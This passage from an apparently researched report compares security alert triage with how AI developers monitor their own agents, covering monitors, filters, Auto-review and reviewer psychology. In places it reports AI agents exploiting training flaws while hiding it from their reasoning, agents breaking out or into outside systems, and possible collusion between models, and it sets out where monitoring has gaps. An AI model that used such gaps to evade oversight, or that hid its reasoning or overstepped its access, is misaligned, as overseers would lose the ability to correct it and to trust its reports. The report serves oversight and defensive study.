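| Aperiodicity | alerts of its type do not recur at regular times | 0.57 |
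| Rarity | alerts of its type are uncommon that day | 0.48 |
| All five combined | the weighted average of the five scores is high | 0.92 |

The researchers set the combined score's weights for each dataset using only the other seven. In one dataset, simulated users and a simulated attack produced 1,819 alerts over 27 days, of which 51 were real. The top tenth by severity contained about eight of the real alerts. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 50, and an analyst could have covered it by reading about seven alerts a day. In another dataset, the top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of the 44 real alerts, but there were so many more alerts per day that an analyst would have had to read about 240 daily to cover it.

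The poor result for rarity, which seems to contradict the common advice to look for unusual events, partly reflects the data. In four of the datasets, attacks caused 31% or more of all alerts, so attack alerts were not rare, and rarity scored 0.20 on average. In the other four, where attacks caused 21% or less, it averaged 0.76. Real queues are much more like the second group, so this study is not a good reason for a security team to discard rarity. The lowest share of alerts caused by attacks in any of the eight datasets was about 0.5%, compared with the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found at a supercomputing centre.

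Waiting also improves the ranking. The best version scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, so it can't give a final score until about half an hour has passed. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier alerts, average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The half-hour delay is a serious problem when someone is deleting backups, though it hardly matters for a slow theft.

This evidence is only indirect for insider programmes. Seven of the eight datasets come from test networks, and the attacks are mostly intrusions by outsiders, who set off several different rules as they break in and move around. An employee who copies one folder may set off a single rule, so the variety of rules would not help much. The researchers grouped alerts by machine or network address because most alerts lacked a username, but an insider programme needs to group them by person. They also didn't test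 the method with analysts, who might distrust the ranking and keep checking the bottom of the list.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company whose logs link people to their devices and accounts, and where some of the attackers are insiders. Matching each event against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false positives a day. Combining signals about the same person or device found 62%, with 290 false positives a day. Also giving less weight to rules that fire often cut false positives to 30 a day and still found 62% of attacks.

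Much of this gain disappeared when Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten but kept the budget at ten false positives a day. Computation per event stayed flat, but the share of attacks that one of the better combinations found within the budget fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to outrank ten times as much ordinary activity. A company that grows tenfold without hiring analysts therefore needs a much better ranking to find the same share of attacks. The simulation is also easier than real conditions because it logs everything and can link every identity. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same methods found the activity of authorised test attackers within the budget only once.

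### Language models that close alerts

A low-ranked alert stays in the queue, where an analyst with spare time might still open it, but the team treats an alert as settled once software closes it. Closing alerts automatically shortens the queue and gives analysts more time for the rest. Security teams have long written rules that close known false alarms, such as those from a scheduled scan. Language models may be able to do the same for alerts that need some investigation, and AI developers use them in a similar way to screen a monitor's alerts before they reach a human reviewer.

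How well a model chooses alerts for review depends heavily on what it can look up. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) gave a small security model only the type of each alert and a rough count of its occurrences. The test data held 1.59 million alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups by machine, alert type and five-minute period, and analysts could review about a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking placed 6.0% of the groups containing attack activity within that quarter, compared with 42.4% when groups were ranked by number of alerts and about 25% expected from random selection. Larger models did little better, with the best reaching 8.1%.

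A ranking that does much worse than chance reflects a real pattern, but in reverse. The attacks in these data probably produced many unremarkable alerts, such as web-server errors, while the model ranked alerts with serious-sounding names higher. Counting alerts works well against an attacker who probes a server thousands of times, but it would be useless against an employee who copies one folder.

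Models do better when they can search the logs. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided the work among several agents that look up users, machines and past behaviour. On records of real investigations, this design had an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools and 0.61 for one without tools. It took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single models took less than one. Several of the researchers work for a security vendor. The paper defines its false-positive rate unusually and doesn't report recall, so a security team can't work out how many real cases the system would have closed.

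In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs from a simulated company. They gave a model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack, and tools for searching the surrounding records. Across five common ways of organising its reasoning, the model sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts to a person and wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

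The records of these investigations show why. In one approach, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. It treated an empty result as evidence of innocence, although it may have searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to check its own answer made the results worse. In one version, the check corrected 16 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Across the approaches, the model also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody would look at a closed alert again.

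The researchers then built a system, AIDA, that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides between them. In one example, the first agent saw seven logins to a mailbox in three minutes and suspected an automated attack. The second pointed out that none had failed and that all came from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects, and the third closed the alert. AIDA wrongly closed seven attack alerts (3.1% of them) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Since 18.0% of all alerts were real, it could not have sent many fewer without missing more attacks.

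Better rules for gathering evidence seem to have prevented most of the wrong closures, so the debate between agents may not be the main reason for the improvement. On a sample of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent working alone missed four of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one, but the full system processed more than five times as much text.

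If AIDA's error rates held in the worked example, AIDA would reduce the 1,009 alerts to about 20, of which 8.7 would be real on average. Reviewers could open them all using less than half their budget. With the 80% recognition rate assumed earlier, they would catch 70% of malicious acts, up from 40% with ranking alone. The model would cost about 11 cents per alert, or about $110 a week.

An insider programme shouldn't rely on this. Two kinds of noisy probing of a web server caused 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five, though five cases are too few to prove anything. Tsegai and colleagues used simulated networks from the same family as those in the *CT0* test and in two of the eight datasets for risk-based alerting, so these studies are less independent than they look. Their main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A stronger model might make fewer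 of these mistakes, but the choice of model matters a lot. With the same instructions, one small open model matched GPT-4.1 and another caught fewer than one attack alert in ten.

A current model still closes too many real cases when nothing limits it. In Canale's simulation, Google's Gemini 4 cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue altogether. A cheaper Gemini model cut false positives to 2.7 a day but lost 17 attacks. When a fixed rule let the cheaper model close an alert only if its stated confidence was high and the risk score was not high, the model lost 11 attacks, but false positives rose to 7.3 a day.

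The most effective arrangement used criteria set in advance to limit which alerts the model could review. Alerts with a high risk score, and rare ones of a severe type, went straight to analysts. In three simulated companies, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached people this way, and the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25, while false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had triggered another alert that stayed open. This redundancy came from spreading suspicion across linked accounts and devices, which also increased the reading to 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 under a simpler grouping. In three further simulated companies, created after the design was final, the model missed four attacks.

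## How AI developers reduce agent activity to a few human reviews

AI developers let language models close most alerts about their agents and prepare the rest for human review. Google DeepMind has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in describing how it monitors its own agents, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

### Twenty transcripts from 10,000 flags

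Anthropic's staff give many tasks to Claude Code, a program that lets the company's Claude models edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how some of this activity reaches a human reader. A supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5, checks at least a tenth of the edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each check covers everything the agent has done so far in that session, so the supervisor sees more than a tenth of all actions. It raises about 10,000 flags a week.

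A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removes the common kinds of false alarm and summarises the remaining transcripts. An AI control researcher reads the summaries, along with about 20 transcripts a week.

That is one transcript for every 500 flags, while the organisation in the worked example audits one alert in 20. The ratio slightly understates the amount of human review, since a long session can raise several flags and the researcher also sees the summaries. But if the researcher picked 20 flags at random, any given flag would have only a 0.2% chance of being chosen, so whether a real case reaches a person depends almost entirely on the filter and the summaries. Anthropic had tested only the supervisor, on artificial cases, and had not evaluated the filter.

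| Test cases | Number | Share the supervisor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from junior researchers working with Apollo Research, a safety laboratory | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that someone edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The supervisor missed about 17 of the 187 subtle attacks. The edited sessions were probably the most realistic test, but there were only five of them. A monitor that caught only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

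The later filter can only lower these recall figures. In Canale's simulated company, a language model that could close any alert wrongly closed those for 12 of 39 detected attacks. If Anthropic's filter lost the same share, recall would fall from 91% to 63% before any human review. The two tasks differ too much for this to be an estimate, but it shows that a supervisor's recall is a poor measure of how well the whole process works.

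### Fifty transcripts a week

By April 2026 Anthropic had reorganised the process around two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the agent's inputs, such as its instructions and the results of earlier commands. They check between 0.02% and 100% of each kind of internal traffic.

A low sampling rate matters less in a long session, because each check by the second monitor can also cover earlier actions. If the monitor checks a quarter of actions at random, a session of ten actions has a 94% chance of at least one check. If it checks 0.02% of actions, the chance is 0.2%. But a check helps only if it comes during or after the harmful act. If the agent does harm in its last action, the monitor that checks a quarter of actions has a 25% chance of checking it.

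The second monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it checks. Other models then discard 95% of those flags and condense the rest, about one in 2,000 checked items, into some 30 summaries a week. Across both monitors, researchers review about 50 transcripts a week by hand and escalate some of them. The number of transcripts reviewed happens to equal the weekly audit budget in the worked example.

Anthropic also tested the filtering that it had left untested in February. It placed five cases from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four reached the list for human attention. With so few cases, the true share that reaches the list could plausibly be anywhere from under a third to nearly all. Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

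*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next full report, again gives about 50 transcripts a week and the same range of sampling rates. Those figures describe the system as of 15 July, the cut-off date given in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). They are already somewhat out of date because Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents after agents had reached outside systems during security tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If researchers still read 50 transcripts a week, they now read a smaller share of the monitored activity.

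Under the same changes, when an agent under test tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. These alerts reach a person faster because they skip the weekly selection, but this only works for conduct that Anthropic could specify in advance.

Anthropic accepts delayed, partial checks partly because it expects a hostile model to act more than once, which would give the monitors another chance. Suppose a model acts on each of *n* opportunities independently, with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is:

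*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

If a model has *n* opportunities to act and independently takes each with probability *p*, its chance of acting exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. When *n* is large, that maximum is about 37%. Anthropic concludes that the model will probably act either never or at least twice, since the chance of that is at least about 63%.

But the 63% includes the times when the model never acts. When *p* is 1/*n*, the model never acts 37% of the time, acts once 37% of the time and acts more than once 26% of the time. If it acts at all, the chance that it acts again is only 42%. The argument works better for a less cautious model. If the model averages three attempts, that chance rises to 84%. Even then, the second attempt gives the monitors a new chance only if it isn't hidden by whatever hid the first.

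### OpenAI's monitors and investigating agents

OpenAI's first figures suggest a similar amount of human review. In March 2026, the company reported that it had monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to its safety and security teams. None set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as sustained scheming.

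A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, or fewer than one for every 10,000 transcripts. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so there were even fewer unplanned cases. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and some they had not. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a well-hidden case.

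OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system. It begins with activation probes, small classifiers that examine the numbers inside a model as it works instead of the text it produces. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tunes the probes for recall and accepts extra false alarms because later stages can remove them. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next stage. It does this because it is still finding out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

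The random sample catches only one in twenty of the cases that the probes miss, so it is more useful for estimating how many they miss. If the sample contained five real cases, the probes would probably have missed about a hundred. When misconduct is very rare, though, the sample may contain no real cases. If the probes missed ten cases, there would be a 60% chance that the sample contained none of them.

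OpenAI sends two kinds of traffic straight to a reviewing model, skipping the probes: frontier reinforcement learning, in which it trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For this traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

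If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses a security investigator to find cases that need intervention and an alignment investigator to find behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person.

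Where OpenAI has turned paging on, an urgent alert typically reaches its security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some alerts also pause the agent's work. Diario TI reports that paging outside frontier training operates only during working hours and is off for internal Codex traffic. Codex is the agent that most resembles an employee with access to company systems, but staff will probably notice an urgent case there only if somebody checks the reports.

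In the system described in March, people reviewed a monitor's alerts. By October, an investigating agent usually examined the case and wrote an account of it before a person was involved. The responder now has much more context but starts from a model's version of events. Flagged cases from OpenAI's outside customers get less human attention because the company does not routinely pass them to its own reviewers, although the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found.

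### Auto-review

OpenAI also checks some actions before an agent carries them out. Its Auto-review system replaces most of the people who would otherwise approve each one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works in Codex.

A Codex agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands without affecting anything else. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox, such as to contact a website. In Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to approve the action, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent because the first one is trying to finish a task and may treat approval as one more obstacle.

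Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. Auto-review approves 713 of them and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stops and asks the user. The user therefore answers three requests instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. The researchers put the general reduction at roughly 200-fold.

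To test whether the reviewing agent agreed with people, the researchers gave it requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Some of its denials may have been correct, since people approve some commands without understanding them. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far in pursuit of its task, for instance by weakening security or deleting data. It also denied 99.3% of requests that resulted from certain kinds of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads). That figure fell to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers considered most of the missed cases minor.

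Suppose that ten of every 10,000 requests would do serious harm. At these rates, Auto-review would deny nine of them, along with about 90 harmless ones. About nine in ten denials would be mistaken, which would be hard to accept if each one opened an inquiry into an employee. But a mistaken denial usually just means the agent has to try another approach, so Auto-review can be strict without using much human time. The remaining harmful request would go ahead without a person seeing it.

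Auto-review checks only the requests it receives. It does not cover what an agent does inside the sandbox, and a harmful request can look innocent. It therefore does not solve the insider problem, and Trębacz and colleagues do not present it as a defence against a model that is hiding its intentions. OpenAI still needs monitors that check whole transcripts.

### Comparison with tiers of analysts

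Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. The first tier triages alerts, the second investigates what remains, and the most senior staff handle confirmed or difficult cases. The AI developers order the work in much the same way but give more of it to software.

| Work | SOC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing obvious false alarms | First-tier analyst | Filtering models | Reviewing model |
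| Investigating what remains | Second-tier analyst | Researcher, with machine summaries | Investigating agents |
| Deciding how to respond | Senior analysts and managers | Staff | Security and training staff |

The arrangements share a weakness, which is that no later tier can correct a mistake on an alert that the first tier closed.

A filtering model in the first tier is more likely than a team of analysts to repeat a mistake, because it applies the same instructions to every similar case. Two analysts may judge the same alert differently, so one might notice a recurring pattern that the other dismissed. The developer can correct the model's mistake everywhere at once, but someone has to find it first, and people are least likely to read closed alerts.

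A first tier made of software is also much easier to enlarge. When alerts double, a SOC has to hire and train people, while a developer can pay for more computing. But more computing doesn't increase the number of transcripts researchers can read. If monitors check twice as much activity and researchers still read 50 transcripts, the monitors have to pass on half as large a share of what they check.

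Research on AI control usually assumes that audits are scarce but reliable, meaning that a person who examines a harmful act will recognise it. Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewers may be less reliable than this. When its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the faults stayed in training for longer.

Anthropic's security team also monitors servers and employees' computers for outside attackers and malicious staff, and the same systems may detect an agent's misconduct. As with employees, these systems record what an agent did but not why, though the agent does not write the records itself.

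### Transcripts and employee logs

The agent that switched off logging may have stated its motive in the transcript, whereas investigators have to infer the engineer's. It may have written that logging was slowing the job down, or that it did not want anyone to see the experiment. The action is the same, but a reviewer would treat the first as a careless shortcut and escalate the second.

A developer can also rerun an agent, which an investigator can't do with an employee. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking recorded tasks and having different models continue from the same point, while another model simulates the tools' responses. OpenAI uses this to compare models, but it could also help a reviewer find out whether an odd decision was a one-off. The simulation is imperfect, and an agent that notices it may behave differently.

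These advantages come with an enormous amount of text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into agents that had broken into another company's systems. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take one full-time reader more than 30 years. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models read the transcripts, and had doubts about whether to trust the results.

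The weekly reviews have the same problem. Reading fifty transcripts of 100,000 tokens each in full would take about 250 hours, which would require nearly eight reviewers who each have 32 hours a week for audits. A smaller team has to read extracts and summaries, and a summary can leave out the one sentence in which the agent explained its actions.

An agent's written reasoning is useful as evidence only while it shows what drives the agent's actions. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents exploit flaws in their training while keeping this out of their written reasoning. If training punished a model whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning, the model might learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. OpenAI therefore leaves the training reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a sample.

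Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to interpret a fall in alerts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is better behaviour, since Astra also did better on other tests of whether it respected limits. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning, which would also reduce the number of flags. Comparing transcripts with network logs, as OpenAI does for sensitive work, helps because the logs record what happened regardless of what the agent wrote.

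### Models that check other models

The checking models have much in common with the agents they watch. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude models, and OpenAI's Auto-review also uses an OpenAI model. Models from one developer probably have similar training data and methods, so even without colluding, they may accept the same bad argument or miss the same fault in a piece of code.

Developers can use an older or weaker model as the monitor, as Anthropic does, according to Diario TI. Such a monitor is less likely to share an aim that emerged in the newer model, but it may not understand what the agent is doing. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at judging what the user wanted, which supports using the strongest model available. No single monitor offers both independence and ability, so there is a good case for using several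 different ones.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models cover for each other. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, and chose a substantial minority of them without using the models' scores. They found few cases where the models had missed something important, and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also ran a few small experiments that gave a model a chance to overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Those experiments are weaker evidence, because the scenarios were probably not very realistic and another Claude model did most of the grading.

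Shared blind spots do the most harm when one check is meant to catch what another misses. Suppose Auto-review misses 10% of harmful actions, and a monitor that reads the transcript afterwards also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 harmful action in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10 in 100 do and the second check adds nothing. Each check has 90% recall in both cases, so to tell the cases apart a developer has to run both checks on the same harmful actions, or have people read some transcripts that no model selected.

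## What reading mostly harmless alerts does to reviewers

Every arrangement described so far ends with a person deciding whether a case is real. The worked example assumed that this person recognises 80% of real cases, and its catch rates fall in proportion if they recognise fewer. When analysts miss real cases, security teams tend to blame "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least four problems with different causes.

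### Four reasons to close a real alert

Suppose an analyst opens the alert about the engineer who copied design files to a USB drive, and wrongly closes it. The analyst may have been reading alerts for seven hours and no longer be taking in the details. Even a rested analyst might close it after months without a real theft, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The analyst may also have stopped trusting the USB rule because it misfired every day that week, or may have been rushing to close 200 alerts before the end of the shift.

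All four problems can occur at once, but fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a break won't improve a badly written rule, and hiring more analysts won't change how rare theft is. Rarity can affect even reviewers who have plenty of time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that neither its monitoring models nor its employees had found any agent action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it worries about.

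Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three measurements: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts take for attacks, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. An organisation has a problem when any of these exceeds what it can tolerate. The definition covers overload and fading attention well, but it can miss the other two problems. If 99% of alerts are harmless, an analyst who closes every alert as harmless decides every case, raises no false alarms and stays 99% accurate all day.

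Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports as evidence that accuracy falls under a steady stream of false alarms. They also list ways overloaded analysts cope, including suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the tool's severity score. Each saves time but makes analysts more likely to miss cases that look minor, as a careful insider's activity usually does.

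### Rarity and the threshold for suspicion

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer's decisions with two numbers. Imagine that each alert leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of harmless alerts vary around an average of 0, and impressions of real cases vary around a higher average. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, *d′*, which measures skill at telling the two apart. The reviewer escalates anything above a threshold, *t*, which measures how much evidence they demand:

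share of real cases escalated (hits) = Φ(*d′* − *t*)

share of harmless cases escalated (false alarms) = Φ(−*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. With a sensitivity of 2, the neutral threshold is halfway between the averages, at 1. The reviewer then recognises 84% of real cases and wrongly escalates 16% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises by one unit, those figures fall to 50% and 2.3%. Misses therefore rise from 16% to 50%, although the reviewer is as skilled as before. A loss of skill would instead increase both kinds of mistake. The table applies this to the fifty ranked audits in the worked example, five of which concern real cases.

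| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Real cases recognised (of 5) | Harmless cases escalated (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, neutral threshold | 84% | 16% | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity 2, threshold one unit higher | 50% | 2.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity 1, neutral threshold | 69% | 31% | 3.5 | 13.9 |

The stricter reviewer makes about 3.5 mistakes in fifty audits and the neutral one makes about 7.9, so a manager who judged reviewers by their accuracy would prefer the one who misses half of the real cases. In fact, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes depends on *p*, the share of cases that are real:

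*t* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ *d′*

When one case in ten is real, this gives a threshold of 2.1, almost exactly the stricter reviewer's. When 0.9% are real, as among all 1,009 alerts in the example, it gives 3.4, and a reviewer who used that threshold would miss 91% of real cases. Raising the threshold when real cases are rare is therefore sensible for a reviewer who regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and not necessarily a sign of laziness or carelessness.

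A miss and a false alarm usually aren't equally bad. When one case in ten is real, the neutral threshold is best if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and when 0.9% are real, it is best if a miss does 111 times as much. Such ratios may well be right for an AI agent's transcripts, but they are harder to justify for employees, because a false alarm does much more harm to them.

### Experiments on rare targets

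Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Many researchers have since repeated the comparison. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications, each comparing searches where targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) with searches where they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Radiologists and airport security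 officers did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise doesn't seem to protect against the effect.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies reported more extreme results, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible results came with enough data to include. Feedback is a more serious concern for alert review, because the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

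Security analysts seldom learn whether they judged an alert correctly, and may never find out that they closed a real one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the rarity effect disappeared without feedback. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, the effect reversed, and people began to count milder examples as the rare thing. An analyst affected this way would escalate trivial policy violations after a few quiet months. Reviewing an alert involves both searching logs and classifying what they contain, so the laboratory results don't settle which way an analyst's threshold for escalating will move. Even without feedback on each alert, analysts know from colleagues and their own closed cases that nearly everything is harmless, and that expectation can shift the threshold too.

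Rare targets may also make people stop looking sooner. Theories of visual search include a second threshold, which sets how long someone searches before giving up. Eye-tracking can distinguish errors where the person looked at the target but failed to recognise it from errors where they never looked at it. A reviewer with a 100,000-token transcript could easily make the second kind of error by stopping before the passage that matters.

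Reviewers may miss some threats because they answer too quickly. When "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, people can press the button before they have finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer and found that this eliminated many of the misses. An undo option is easy to give analysts, but it helps only those who realise their mistake at once.

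Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 members of the public with targets in 10% or 50% of searches, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that sensitivity stays the same, because inattentive people should get worse at telling targets from everything else. If Dewis and colleagues are right, breaks would reduce the misses caused by rarity as well as those caused by long shifts.

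Nearly all of this work uses rates well above those in security. Most of the rare conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. One exception used records from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may not care much about a miss, but the result suggests that detection depends on how rare each kind of target is. A reviewer who sees crude thefts every week could still be unprepared for an unusual one.

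### Rare attacks by email

Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) studied the same question in computer security instead of with pictures. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer.

The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). At the 1% attack rate, each student received three attacks, so if a third of the students were in that group, the result depends on about 33 emails. The result agrees with the larger literature on pictures, which makes it more believable.

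Sawyer and Hancock see a paradox in automated defences, which make attacks rarer and so make people worse at noticing those that get through. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 emails are attacks and people miss 16% of them, so eight succeed. If a new filter removes 40 of the attacks and people miss half of the remaining ten, five succeed. The filter has removed 80% of attacks but reduced the number that succeed only from eight to five.

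Triage that ranks alerts well removes harmless ones, so real cases make up a larger share of the alerts reviewers see. An email filter does the opposite, making attacks rarer by removing them before a person sees them.

### What SOC analysts report

The best-known account of how false alarms affect analysts is *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming. Eleven sometimes relied on experience and intuition rather than alerts to detect attacks.

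The interviewees distinguished between false alarms and benign triggers, which statistics usually combine. A false alarm goes off when nothing relevant to security has happened, perhaps because the rule is too loose. A benign trigger is a correct match with an innocent explanation, as at the supercomputing centre. For example, a rule might detect an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. Most of what analysts called false positives were benign triggers.

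Many false alarms give an analyst good reason to pay a monitor less attention, because they are evidence that it is unreliable. A benign trigger shows only that the monitor lacks a fact about the organisation, and adding that fact may prevent many similar alerts. The engineer's USB alert, for example, would be a benign trigger if a manager had asked for a handover copy. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts begin with the tools they trust, so they may leave a real alert from a distrusted tool until last.

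Alahmadi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2013 breach of Target, the US retailer. A new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also switched off the detector's automatic deletion of malicious files. They suggest that scepticism about the tool contributed, but events would look much the same if the Minneapolis team had been overloaded.

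However, a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since someone who counts benign triggers as correct alerts will report few false positives. Neither study measured whether distrust caused analysts to miss attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues also recruited through senior managers, so analysts may have been careful about what they admitted.

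Much of the research on SOCs relies on self-report in this way. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched the literature and found 55 papers that included a user study. At least 43 of these record what people say about their work (34 used interviews and nine used questionnaires). Seven gave people a task and observed how they did it. Interviews are good for finding out what annoys analysts, but they can't reveal attacks that the analysts never noticed.

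### What SOC analysts get wrong

Moosmann and colleagues ran an experiment in a European SOC. Twelve full-time analysts each had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the SOC's own past alerts, using their normal tools, and to explain each decision. Two of the cases were real attacks. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, but gave a correct explanation for fewer than a third of the 72.

| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Also explained correctly |
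|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (harmless) | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic (harmless) | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (harmless) | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmission (harmless) | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script (real) | 10 | 4 |

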